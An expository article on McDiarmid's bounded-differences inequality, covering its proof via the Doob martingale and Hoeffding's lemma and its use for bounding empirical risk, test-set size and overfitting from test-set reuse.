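# McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality, and what it says about sample averages and empirical risk

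## What McDiarmid's inequality says

McDiarmid's inequality applies to quantities that depend on many independent random inputs. If no single input can change such a quantity by much, the quantity is unlikely to be far from its expected value, and the inequality bounds the probability that it strays by a given distance. It is one of the concentration inequalities, which limit how far a random quantity spreads around a typical value. It is also called the bounded differences inequality or the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality (Zhao, *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*). Combinatorialists use it to study random graphs, and information theorists use it to study error-correcting codes. In statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs learn from examples, its main use is to compare a predictor's performance on the data at hand with its performance on new data.

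Suppose a spam filter sorts 1,000 emails with known correct labels and gets 80 wrong, an error rate of 8%. How far from 8% could its error rate on all future mail be?

### Loss, risk and the gap between them

The filter is a predictor, a function that takes an input (here the text of an email) and returns a guess at its label. An example is one input together with its correct label. The 1,000 labelled emails form the sample, and n is the number of examples in it. The usual model treats each example as a random draw from a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible example. It also assumes that the draws are independent, so seeing some of them does not help anyone guess the others. The distribution represents whatever mixture of people and machines sends mail to this address, and nobody can write it down.

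A loss is a number, here usually between 0 and 1, that scores how badly a predictor did on one example. For the spam filter, we can use the simplest one, the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Some losses have no upper limit. UBC's course notes *Setup; ERM* (2023) include the logistic loss, which grows towards infinity as a predictor becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

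The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution as the sample. The empirical risk is its average loss over the sample. With the zero-one loss, the risk is the probability of an error on a new email, and the empirical risk is the fraction of errors on the emails in the sample. Bousquet points out in the lecture course *Statistical Learning Theory* that the theory needs both because the distribution is unknown, so we can measure a predictor's agreement with the data but not its risk. The generalization gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. The spam filter has an empirical risk of 0.08 and an unknown risk, so how well it will do on future mail depends on the size of the gap.

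No answer based on a sample can be certain. A filter that misjudges half of all mail could, by luck, classify 920 out of 1,000 emails correctly, though the probability is tiny. Any guarantee therefore comes with a failure probability δ, a limit chosen in advance on the probability that the random draw of the sample makes the guarantee false. At δ = 0.05, if many people each drew their own 1,000 emails and computed a guarantee, at most about one in twenty would get a false one.

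### The condition and the bound

The empirical risk is one function of the sample among many, and the inequality covers a great number of the others. So its statement starts from a general function f that takes n inputs x_1, …, x_n and returns a number. The inputs can be numbers, emails or anything else, and Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid's Inequality*, gives each input its own set of possible values. The function satisfies the bounded-differences condition if there are constants c_1, …, c_n such that, for every i,

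|f(x_1, …, x_i, …, x_n) − f(x_1, …, x_i′, …, x_n)| ≤ c_i

for all possible values of the inputs and every replacement x_i′. In words: replace input number i, hold all the others fixed, and f changes by at most c_i. The numbers c_1, …, c_n are the difference constants. This is a worst-case condition. It has to hold for every value an input could take, including values that almost never turn up.

Now let the inputs be independent random variables X_1, …, X_n. Then f(X_1, …, X_n) is a random number too. Write f for it, for short, and E f for its expected value. McDiarmid's inequality is the following bound, valid for every t > 0:

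P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σc_i²)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and Σc_i² is the sum c_1² + … + c_n². A limit of this kind, on the probability that a random quantity exceeds its expected value by t or more, is a tail bound. The function −f has the same difference constants as f, so the same limit applies on the other side:

P(f − E f ≤ −t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σc_i²)

Adding the two gives the two-sided form:

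P(|f − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σc_i²)

Suppose there are n = 1,000 inputs and every c_i is 1. Changing all the inputs could move f by as much as 1,000, but the probability that f exceeds its expected value by 60 or more is at most exp(−7.2), about 0.0007. Doubling t raises the bound to its fourth power, so for an excess of 120 the bound is exp(−28.8), which is less than one in a trillion. When every c_i equals c, the total possible movement grows like c·n, while the fluctuations that remain reasonably likely under the bound grow only like c·√n.

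In practice people usually fix the failure probability first and then ask for the distance. Set the right-hand side of the one-sided bound equal to δ and take logarithms. This gives 2t² / Σc_i² = ln(1/δ), and hence t = sqrt(Σc_i² ln(1/δ) / 2). So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

f ≤ E f + sqrt(Σc_i² ln(1/δ) / 2)

The lower tail gives the matching statement, that f is at least E f minus the same margin. For both bounds to hold at once with total failure probability δ, ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). The margin grows slowly as δ shrinks, because it depends on δ only through the square root of a logarithm. Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.0005 widens the one-sided margin by about 59%. The difference constants matter much more, since halving all of them halves the margin.

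### Checking the condition on three functions

Let f be the average of n numbers that all lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one number changes the sum by at most 1 and the average by at most 1/n. So c_i = 1/n for every i, the sum of the squares is n · (1/n²) = 1/n, and the one-sided bound becomes exp(−2nt²). Raginsky and Sason (2014), in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding*, derive Hoeffding's inequality, the older result for sums of independent bounded numbers, as a special case in this way. The spam filter's empirical risk is an average of this kind. If the filter was finished before the 1,000 emails were drawn, its expected empirical risk equals its risk. At δ = 0.05, the margin is then sqrt(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.039, which puts the filter's true error rate below about 12%.

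McDiarmid's inequality also applies to the number of distinct values in a sample. Let f be the number of different values that turn up in n draws, with replacement, from some collection. Replacing one draw removes the old value from the count if no other draw produced it, and adds the new value if no other draw produced that one. The count therefore changes by at most 1, so we can take every c_i to be 1, and the sum of their squares is n. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly because the count is not a sum of independent terms. It adds 1 for each value that turns up, and whether one value turns up affects the chance that another does, since each draw produces only one value.

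Zhao, like Raginsky and Sason, works out a version of this example in which f counts how many of n equally likely values never turn up in n draws. The expected number of missing values is n(1 − 1/n)^n, which lies between (n − 1)/e and n/e. For n = 1,000 it is about 368, which leaves about 632 distinct values. The two-sided margin at δ = 0.05 is sqrt(1,000 · ln 40 / 2), or about 43. So 1,000 draws from 1,000 equally likely values produce between 589 and 676 distinct values at least 95% of the time.

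The condition fails for a sum of numbers that can be arbitrarily large. Replacing x_i by x_i′ changes the sum by |x_i′ − x_i|, which has no upper limit, so there is no finite c_i and the inequality gives no information. The same is true of an average, even if large values are extremely rare, because the condition depends only on which values are possible. Sums of independent draws from a bell curve do concentrate, but a proof has to use how likely the large values are. The condition also fails for an average of logistic losses when the predictor's scores have no limit. *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality* (2026) extends the theorem to some functions whose differences have no uniform bound.

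### What it requires and what it leaves to be found

The inequality can be applied without a formula for f or its distribution. The standard illustration is the chromatic number of a random graph, in which each pair of n points is joined independently with probability p. The chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no two joined points share a colour. There is no simple formula for it, but in Zhao's account of a 1987 theorem by Shamir and Spencer, finding the difference constants takes one line. Input i is the list of connections from point i to the points before it. If we replace that list with any other, a colouring that worked before still works once point i gets a brand-new colour, so the chromatic number rises by at most 1. The same argument in reverse shows that it falls by at most 1. With a million points, then, the chromatic number is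 within about 1,360 of its expected value with probability at least 95%.

The inputs in that example are not numbers, and they have different distributions, since the second point's list has one entry and the last point's has 999,999. The theorem still applies because Raginsky and Sason state it for inputs that are independent but not necessarily identically distributed. The bound does not depend on the probability p, so the guarantee is the same whether or not p is known. The only requirement on the inputs is independence. If all 1,000 emails were copies of a single email, for instance, the average loss would vary as much as a single loss.

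The bound limits how far f is likely to be from E f, but it doesn't help find E f. Shamir and Spencer proved their result without knowing the expected chromatic number. Bollobás showed a year later, using a separate argument, that for p = 1/2 the chromatic number is close to n/(2 log₂ n) for large n, which is roughly 25,000 for a million points.

This limitation matters in learning theory. Suppose that coin flips decide all the labels, no input ever repeats, and a predictor memorizes its sample. Its empirical risk is 0 on every sample, so all the difference constants are 0 and the empirical risk always equals its expected value. The risk is 1/2, because the predictor can only guess on a new input. McDiarmid's inequality holds here, but it bounds only the deviation of the empirical risk from its expected value. The generalization gap of 1/2 lies entirely between the expected empirical risk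 and the risk, so it has to be controlled by other means.

### Where it came from

Wassily Hoeffding proved the version for sums of independent bounded variables in 1963. In *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables*, Azuma (1967) studied how weighted sums of a martingale's steps behave in the long run. A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value, like a gambler's balance in a fair game. The estimate that later authors took up is a short preliminary lemma in that paper. According to Raginsky and Sason, Shamir and Spencer introduced the resulting inequality to computer scientists with their theorem on the chromatic number.

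Colin McDiarmid's survey "On the method of bounded differences", published in *Surveys in combinatorics, 1989*, is the usual reference for the version of the inequality that covers general functions. Papers in distant fields still quote the theorem in essentially that form, including *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), on auditing automated decisions, and *Gaussian concentration, integral probability metrics, and coupling functionals for infinite lattice systems* (2026).

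McDiarmid's bound is also sharper than exp(−t² / (2Σc_i²)), the bound from applying the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality directly to a function with difference constants c_i. McDiarmid's exponent is four times as large. For the number of distinct values among 1,000 draws, Azuma–Hoeffding bounds the probability of a deviation of 63 or more in either direction by about 27%, while McDiarmid's inequality bounds it by about 0.07%.

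## The proof, step by step

The difference f − E f is a sum of n steps, one for each input. Each step is small and has expected value 0 whatever the earlier steps were. Such a sum gets far from 0 only if many steps go the same way, and the proof bounds the probability of that.

### Revealing the inputs one at a time

Suppose we learn the inputs in order, X_1 first, and revise our forecast of f each time. Let Z_k be the forecast after k inputs, which is the expected value of f given X_1, …, X_k. The forecast starts at Z_0 = E f and ends at Z_n = f, when we know every input. The sequence Z_0, …, Z_n is the Doob martingale of f.

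Zhao draws this sequence for the chromatic number of a random graph on three points, where each of the three possible connections is one input and is present with probability 1/2. The points need one colour if there are no connections, three if all three are present, and two otherwise, so Z_0 = 2. If the first connection is present, the forecast rises to 2.25, because one colour is now impossible and three colours have probability 1/4. If it is absent, the forecast falls to 1.75. The second connection moves the forecast by another 0.25, up or down. If the first two are both present, Z_2 is 2.5 and the last connection determines whether the chromatic number is 3 or 2. If only one of them is present, Z_2 is 2 and the last connection makes no difference.

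Write D_k = Z_k − Z_{k−1} for the step at input k. The intermediate forecasts cancel when we add the steps up, so

f − E f = D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n

Given the first k − 1 inputs, the expected value of D_k is 0, because the old forecast is the average of the possible new ones, weighted by their probabilities, just as 2 is the average of 2.25 and 1.75. This result holds whether or not the inputs are independent.

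### Each step lies in a short interval

Now hold the first k − 1 inputs at some values x_1, …, x_{k−1}, and compare the forecasts that follow from two possible values of the next input, x and x′. When the inputs are independent, the forecast after X_k = x is

E f(x_1, …, x_{k−1}, x, X_{k+1}, …, X_n)

where only the later inputs are random. The forecast after X_k = x′ is the same expression with x′ in place of x. The difference between the two forecasts is therefore the expected value of

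f(x_1, …, x_{k−1}, x, X_{k+1}, …, X_n) − f(x_1, …, x_{k−1}, x′, X_{k+1}, …, X_n)

The two terms differ only in input k, so the bounded-differences condition limits this quantity to c_k for every outcome of the later inputs, and its expected value is also at most c_k. So, given the past, no two possible values of Z_k are more than c_k apart, and they all lie in an interval of length at most c_k. Subtracting Z_{k−1}, which the past determines, gives D_k and only shifts the interval, so D_k also lies in an interval of length at most c_k. This interval contains 0, because a variable with expected value 0 can't always be positive or always negative. Its position can depend on the past, but its length is always at most c_k.

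Carnegie Mellon University's *Details and Complements for Lecture 6* (2021) identifies this as the step that needs independence. The later inputs have the same distribution whether X_k is x or x′. Both forecasts therefore average over the same outcomes, and we can subtract one from the other outcome by outcome.

The inequality can fail when the inputs are not independent. Suppose we flip one fair coin and set all n inputs to 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Their average f satisfies the bounded-differences condition with c_i = 1/n, because the condition concerns f as a function, including its values at combinations of inputs that never occur. But f is always 0 or 1 and its mean is 1/2, so it always lies exactly 1/2 from its mean. With n = 1,000, the inequality would limit the probability that f exceeds its mean by at least 1/2 to exp(−500), but the actual probability is 1/2.

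The forecasts still form a martingale in this example. But the first input determines all the others, so the first step moves the forecast from 1/2 to 0 or 1, and every later step is 0. The first step ranges over an interval of length 1, while the difference constant would allow only 1/1,000. Versions of the inequality for dependent inputs, covered later, have to account for the extra length.

### Hoeffding's lemma

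Short steps alone are not enough, since they could all go the same way. We also have to use the fact that each step has expected value 0, and exponentials are a convenient way to do it. For a number λ > 0, exp(λ(D_1 + … + D_n)) is the product of the factors exp(λD_k), and we can average a product one factor at a time. So we need a limit on the expected value of exp(λD) for a single step D. Hoeffding's lemma provides one. If D has expected value 0 and lies in an interval of length c, then for every λ

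E exp(λD) ≤ exp(λ²c²/8)

To prove it, let K(λ) = ln E exp(λD). We want to show that K(λ) is at most λ²c²/8. At λ = 0 the exponential is 1, so K(0) = 0. The first derivative is

K′(λ) = E[D exp(λD)] / E exp(λD)

This is again an expected value of D, but under altered probabilities. Take each possible value d and multiply its probability by exp(λd) / E exp(λD). The new probabilities still add up to 1, and for positive λ they favour larger values. They make up the tilted distribution, and K′(λ) is its mean. At λ = 0 there is no tilt, so K′(0) is just the expected value of D, which is 0. Differentiating once more gives

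K″(λ) = E[D² exp(λD)] / E exp(λD) − K′(λ)²

which is the expected square minus the square of the mean, both under the tilted distribution. In other words, K″(λ) is the variance of the tilted distribution.

Tilting changes how likely the values are but can't create new ones, so the tilted distribution stays within the same interval of length c. Any random variable on such an interval has variance at most c²/4. Variance is the expected squared distance from the mean, which is never larger than the expected squared distance from any other point. Every value is within c/2 of the interval's midpoint, so the expected squared distance from the midpoint is at most c²/4, and the variance is too.

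So K(0) = 0, K′(0) = 0, and K″ never exceeds c²/4. Integrating twice gives K(λ) ≤ (c²/4)(λ²/2) = λ²c²/8, which proves the lemma. For a step that is +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability, c = 1, and at λ = 1 the expected exponential is 1.128, below the bound of 1.133.

Raginsky and Sason, like Zhao, prove the lemma another way. The curve exp(λd) bends upwards, so over the interval it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. Replacing the curve with this line reduces the problem to a variable that takes only the two end values, and a short calculation then gives the same bound. The tilting argument is a little longer, but it shows that the lemma is a statement about variance.

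### Multiplying the steps and choosing λ

We can now put the steps together, starting from the last. Split off the factor for the last input:

E exp(λ(f − E f)) = E[exp(λ(D_1 + … + D_{n−1})) · exp(λD_n)]

Once we know the first n − 1 inputs, the first factor is a fixed number. The second factor still depends on X_n, and by Hoeffding's lemma its expected value given the past is at most exp(λ²c_n²/8). This limit is the same for every past, because the lemma depends on the length of the interval and not on its position. So we can take it outside the expected value, which leaves the same problem with one step fewer. Repeating this n times gives

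E exp(λ(f − E f)) ≤ exp(λ² Σc_i² / 8)

What remains is to turn this into a limit on a probability. Markov's inequality states that a random quantity Y that is never negative satisfies P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E Y / a for every a > 0. (Whenever Y is at least a, it contributes at least a to its own average.) For λ > 0, f − E f is at least t exactly when exp(λ(f − E f)) is at least exp(λt). So

P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt + λ² Σc_i² / 8)

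This move from probabilities to exponentials is called the Chernoff method. Raginsky and Sason trace the name to a 1952 paper by Herman Chernoff and the technique to a 1927 probability textbook by Sergei Bernstein.

The inequality holds for every positive λ, so we can pick the best one. The exponent is a quadratic in λ, and its derivative −t + λΣc_i²/4 is zero at

λ = 4t / Σc_i²

With this choice the first term of the exponent is −4t²/Σc_i² and the second is +2t²/Σc_i². Their sum is −2t²/Σc_i², which gives McDiarmid's inequality for the upper tail. The lower tail follows by applying the same argument to −f.

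The bound depends heavily on λ. With 1,000 inputs, every c_i equal to 1 and t = 60, the best λ is 0.24, which gives the earlier bound of about 0.0007. At λ = 0.1 the bound is about 0.009. At λ = 0.5 it is about 3.5, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

The proof gives slightly more than the theorem. Raginsky and Sason point out that bounds of this kind also apply to the whole sequence of forecasts, so exp(−2t²/Σc_i²) is an upper bound on the probability that any of Z_1, …, Z_n exceeds E f by t or more, where Z_n = f.

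### Where the constant 2 comes from

If v = Σc_i²/4, the bound on the expected exponential is exp(λ²v/2), and the final bound is exp(−t²/(2v)). For a normal variable with mean zero and variance v, the expected exponential is exactly exp(λ²v/2), so the Chernoff method gives the same final bound. The constant 2 in McDiarmid's exponent is 1/(2 · 1/4), where 1/4 is the largest possible variance of a variable confined to an interval of length 1.

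The usual form of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality assumes only that each step of a martingale is at most c_k in size, so the step lies between −c_k and +c_k, an interval of length 2c_k. Hoeffding's lemma then gives the bound exp(λ²c_k²/2) for each step. The exponent is four times as large as in McDiarmid's proof because the lemma squares the interval's length. Choosing the best λ as before gives exp(−t² / (2Σc_i²)).

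A step of the Doob martingale satisfies Azuma's assumption, since its interval has length at most c_k and contains 0. But the assumption also allows a step that, given the past, could either rise or fall by nearly c_k, which an interval of that length rules out. In *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*, Aspnes explains the gap in the same way, writing that the direct use of Azuma–Hoeffding "turns out to overestimate the possible range" of the next forecast.

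Azuma's argument gives a weaker constant here, but its exponent is exact when each step is +d or −d with equal probability. Raginsky and Sason show this using the central limit theorem, by which sums of many such steps approach a bell curve. McDiarmid's inequality gives the same exponent in this case. Replacing −d by +d changes the sum by 2d, so the difference constants are 2d, and squaring them cancels the factor of four.

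The factor matters more to someone who pays for labelled examples than it does in theorems about very large graphs. For the spam filter of the previous section, tested on 1,000 emails at δ = 0.05, Azuma's constant would give a margin of 0.077 instead of 0.039, and getting back to 0.039 would take 4,000 emails. Zhao tells students of combinatorics that they really should not care about the factor, which is fair advice for theorems about very large graphs.

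### A bound on the variance

The same steps give a limit on the variance of f:

Var f ≤ Σc_i² / 4

If j < k, then once we know the first k − 1 inputs, the step D_j is fixed and the step D_k has expected value 0, so the product D_j D_k also has expected value 0. The steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Given the past, each D_k has mean 0 and lies in an interval of length at most c_k, so its expected square is at most c_k²/4. Summing over k gives the bound. As before, independence is needed only to limit the length of the interval. In the copied-coin example the steps are still uncorrelated, but the variance of f is 1/4, far above the 1/(4n) the formula would give.

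For the average of n independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, the variance is 1/(4n), which equals the bound. For the number of distinct values in 1,000 draws from 1,000 equally likely values, the bound on the variance is 250, so the standard deviation is at most about 16. Its true value is about 10.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that f deviates from its mean by t or more in either direction is at most Var f / t², so a variance bound already limits the tails. With Σc_i² = 1,000 and t = 60, this gives about 7%, while the two-sided form of McDiarmid's inequality gives about 0.15%. The gap widens quickly as t grows, because the Chebyshev limit falls only like 1/t².

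### What the proof gives away

The proof replaces an exact quantity with a larger, simpler one at three points, one of which is the interval length for each step. We used c_k, the largest change that input k can cause for any values of the other inputs. But the forecast averages over the inputs still to come, and the averaged change can be much smaller. In the three-point graph, one connection can change the chromatic number by 1, so every c_i is 1 and the squares sum to 3. The first two steps each range over an interval of length only 0.5, and the squares of the true lengths sum to at most 1.5. Zhao notes that the martingale form of the theorem accepts these smaller lengths, which here doubles the exponent.

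Hoeffding's lemma is also loose. It uses the largest variance possible on an interval of length c, which occurs only when the variable takes each endpoint with probability 1/2. A step that equals 0.99 with probability 1% and −0.01 otherwise has an expected exponential of about 1.007 at λ = 1, while the lemma's bound is 1.133. Raginsky and Sason present a sharper version by Daniel Berend and Aryeh Kontorovich, which uses the position of the mean within the interval. When the mean lies 1% of the way along, as in this example, the 1/8 in the lemma falls to about 0.053. Ignoring the mean's position loosens the bound most for predictors that are rarely wrong.

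The last loss comes from Markov's inequality, which bounds the indicator of the event f − E f ≥ t by an exponential function that lies above it almost everywhere. This loss remains even when the other two vanish, as they do for a sum of independent fair coins. For such a sum with many terms, the probability of exceeding the mean by three standard deviations is about 0.13%, while the bound is exp(−4.5), about 1.1%.

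### Proofs checked by computer

It is easy to make a small mistake in this proof, especially in the constant. Two groups have written it out in languages that let a computer check every step. *Theory McDiarmid_Inequality*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, verifies Lemma 1.2 of McDiarmid's 1989 survey using the Isabelle system.

The newer proof is in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs. Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley’s Entropy Integral*, built it on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already checked in Lean, and especially on its probability theory. McDiarmid's inequality is one step in a longer argument, which starts from the definition of Rademacher complexity, a measure of how rich a class of predictors is, and ends with bounds on the generalization gap that hold for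 a whole class at once.

The version from a year earlier, *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), contains the formal statement. It assumes independent inputs and the bounded-differences condition. Instead of dividing by Σc_i², it uses any number s ≥ 0 with s·Σc_i² ≤ 1, and the bound becomes exp(−2st²). Setting s = 1/Σc_i² gives the usual form, and the statement still makes sense when every c_i is 0.

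The 2025 version includes a separate formal proof of Hoeffding's lemma, which uses the tilted distribution and Mathlib's material on tilting. The proof also uses the c²/4 bound on the variance, known as Popoviciu's inequality, which co-author Kei Tsukamoto had submitted to Mathlib in October 2024. In the Lean community (2024) discussion of that submission, the Mathlib contributor Rémy Degenne recalled an earlier attempt to add Hoeffding's inequality. A colleague had thought it a pity not to prove Azuma–Hoeffding at the same time, since the same proof works for all martingales. Sonoda and colleagues nevertheless proved McDiarmid's inequality for functions of independent inputs without using Azuma–Hoeffding.

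## A predictor fixed in advance, tested on fresh data

Someone finishes a predictor, then draws n new examples and averages its losses on them. The spam filter was in this situation. Let f be the average. For losses between 0 and 1, we have already seen that every c_i is 1/n. If the losses lie between a and b instead, every c_i is (b − a)/n, the squares add up to (b − a)²/n, and McDiarmid's inequality becomes

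P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²)

This is Hoeffding's inequality for an average. Lugosi (2004), in *Concentration-of-measure inequalities*, proves it without martingales, because the expected exponential of a sum of independent terms is the product of their expected exponentials. Lugosi credits Chernoff and Okamoto with the case of binomial counts, such as the number of errors on n emails.

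Each test example comes from the same distribution as future examples, so the expected loss on each one is the risk, and so is the expected average, E f. The inequality therefore bounds the generalization gap, which it could not do for the memorizing predictor of the first section.

### How many examples a test needs

Setting the two-sided bound equal to δ gives the margin

t = (b − a) · sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

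For losses between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is ±0.043 at n = 1,000 and ±0.0136 at n = 10,000. The spam filter made 80 errors in 1,000 emails, so the interval for its true error rate is 3.7% to 12.3%. The margin is proportional to the range of the loss. If a program forecasts delivery times and its loss is the error in minutes, capped at 30, then 1,000 deliveries give a margin of about 1.3 minutes.

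Solving for n gives the size of test set that a chosen margin requires:

n = (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For losses between 0 and 1, a margin of ±0.01 at δ = 0.05 requires 18,445 examples. Halving the margin quadruples that number, while cutting δ to 0.01 with the margin still at ±0.01 raises it only to 26,492.

Many practitioners would use the normal approximation instead. When the risk is 1/2, the average of 1,000 zero-one losses has a standard deviation of 0.0158. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard deviations, or ±0.031, compared with ±0.043 from Hoeffding's inequality. By the same approximation, a margin of ±0.01 requires 9,604 examples, about half as many as under Hoeffding's inequality.

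The difference comes from the Markov step in the proof, which is loose even for fair coins. Lugosi writes the probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by y standard deviations as roughly exp(−y²/2) divided by y·sqrt(2π). Hoeffding's bound has the exponential but not the divisor. Bentkus (2004) reports in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors.

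The normal approximation comes with no guarantee at any particular n. For example, if a filter makes no errors on 1,000 emails and we estimate the variance from those emails, the approximate interval has zero width, although the filter's risk may well be above zero. Hoeffding's margin holds for every n and every distribution, but it is wider than necessary for predictors that are rarely wrong. A later section gives narrower intervals for them.

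### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure before anyone draws the data. With probability at least 95%, the sample will produce an interval that contains the filter's risk. The risk is a fixed number that we don't know, and the interval is random because we compute it from a random sample. The theorem therefore does not imply that this filter's risk has a 95% probability of lying between 3.7% and 12.3%, the interval we computed from this particular sample.

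A filter that tosses a fair coin for every email has a risk of exactly 1/2. If its empirical risk on 1,000 test emails is 0.44, the interval runs from about 0.397 to 0.483 and does not contain the true risk. Only about one sample in 6,000 gives an empirical risk this far from 1/2, so the guarantee still holds, but it doesn't help someone who has that sample. To give a probability for one particular filter's risk, we would also have to state how likely the different risks were before the test, and Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about that.

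The guarantee also requires the test examples to be independent draws. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) describes a Kaggle contest with about 4,000 test examples, all brain recordings from seven people. If those examples were independent, the margin would be ±0.021. If each person's recordings were all alike, the sample would contain only seven independent examples, and the margin would be ±0.51, which is useless for an error rate.

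Future cases must also come from the same distribution as the sample. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has 10,000 test images and hence a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. Benjamin Recht and colleagues later assembled a new test set using the original collection procedure, and the accuracy of existing models fell by 3% to 15%. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, attribute these drops largely to a shift in the distribution. So even a careful attempt to repeat the original sampling changed accuracy by what was usually several times the margin. The order of the models hardly changed, which suggests that test scores are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting their error rates.

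### Testing many predictors on one sample

A predictor fixed in advance may have had any amount of training, as long as the training used other data. This is why people commonly split their labelled examples into a training set and a test set. If the test examples were used to build the predictor, each loss would depend on the whole sample through the predictor, so the losses would no longer be independent and their expected value might not be the risk.

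Now suppose k predictors are all finished before the test, and one sample serves to test them all. For each one, the probability that its empirical risk is off by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2nt²), taking losses between 0 and 1. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it requires no independence between the events, which matters because all k predictors share the same examples. So

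P(some predictor is off by t or more) ≤ 2k exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin that holds for all k predictors at once:

t = sqrt(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

The number of predictors enters only through a logarithm, so testing many of them costs little. These are the values at δ = 0.05:

| Predictors tested | Margin with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|
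| 1 | ±0.0136 | 18,445 |
| 10 | ±0.0173 | 29,958 |
| 1,000 | ±0.0230 | 52,984 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.0296 | 87,522 |

Because the margin holds for all the predictors at once, it also holds for whichever one scored best, whereas the single-predictor margin does not. If 1,000 filters all guess at random, independently of each other, the best of them will typically show an error rate of about 48.4% on 10,000 emails. More than nine times in ten, at least one filter's measured error rate will be below its true 50% by more than the single-predictor margin of 0.0136.

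The union bound also limits how much worse the winner can be than the predictor with the lowest risk. The winner's risk is at most its empirical risk plus t. Its empirical risk is no higher than the best predictor's empirical risk, which is at most the best predictor's risk plus t. So the winner's risk is within 2t of the best predictor's, or 0.046 for 1,000 predictors and 10,000 examples.

Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that no method of estimating the lowest risk among k predictors can have a worst-case error below the order of sqrt(ln k / n), even when all k are fixed beforehand. The union bound is infinite for a class with infinitely many predictors, so the next section replaces it.

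### Choosing the next predictor after seeing the last score

In practice people usually test one predictor, look at the score, change something and test again on the same sample. The second predictor then depends on the sample through the first score, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

Blum and Hardt show how far this can go with an attack that uses no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits k random lists of answers for a test set with two equally likely labels, keeps the lists that score better than chance, and then submits the answer that most of the kept lists give for each example. With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, about 500 lists are kept, and each agrees with the hidden labels on about 50.4% of the examples. Majority voting combines these small advantages, so the final answers are right on about 57% of the test examples, but the same method is right only half the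 time on new data.

The union bound for 1,001 predictors fixed in advance would allow a discrepancy of 2.3 points, but the attack produces one of about 7 points with a single adaptive step at the end. In general the false gain is of order sqrt(k/n), which grows much faster with k than sqrt(ln k / n). Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the false gain is smaller when there are many possible labels.

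A union bound is still possible, but it has to cover every predictor that could have been submitted. With zero-one loss and 10,000 examples, a score takes one of 10,001 values. If a fixed rule chooses each predictor from the past scores, the 1,000th predictor could be any of up to 10,001^999 candidates, one for each history of 999 scores. The rule determines all of these candidates before the sample is drawn, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each. The margin over that many candidates is ±0.68, which is too wide to be useful.

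Revealing less about the test results shrinks the list of possible predictors. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let an AI research agent submit models and told it only whether each one beat the previous best. With at most 50 submissions, the seventh improvement can arise from about 14 million histories. For 5,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.7 points for the seventh improvement and 2.4 points for the first. The agent did about as well on separate data as agents that saw full scores.

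Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a rounded score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old score. They suggest that reusing a test set often does little harm because researchers who react only to clear improvements are, in effect, following the same rule.

### How much damage reuse does in practice

The damage is usually small when the test set is large and used in the ordinary way. Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants see their score on a public part of the test set, while a private part decides the final ranking. The difference between the two scores measures how much contestants have fitted the public part. In competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores agreed closely, and the likely effect of this fitting on the best entries was typically under one percentage point. The exceptions included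 the brain-recording contest and one with only 90 public test examples.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the inflation directly. They trained 36,000 models, drew 30 random settings in each run, and compared the setting that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by up to 2.81 points on a language task with only 2,767 examples in all. The top-ranked model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. But random search never uses one score to choose the next setting, so the experiment measures only the inflation from picking a winner from a fixed list, which the union bound already covers. It is weak evidence about a researcher who adapts. The Kaggle contestants did adapt, so their results are more reassuring on that point.

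Small test sets are more vulnerable. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work that often found worse performance on test data than on validation data, especially with about 1,000 observations or fewer. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes one competition entry scored on 103 public frames. Changes that gained more than about 0.01 on the public frames tended to hold up on the private ones, and smaller gains did not. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, developers in the ARC Prize, an abstract-puzzle contest, had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even if all 10,000 entries had been fixed in advance, the union bound would allow an error of 25 percentage points in either direction.

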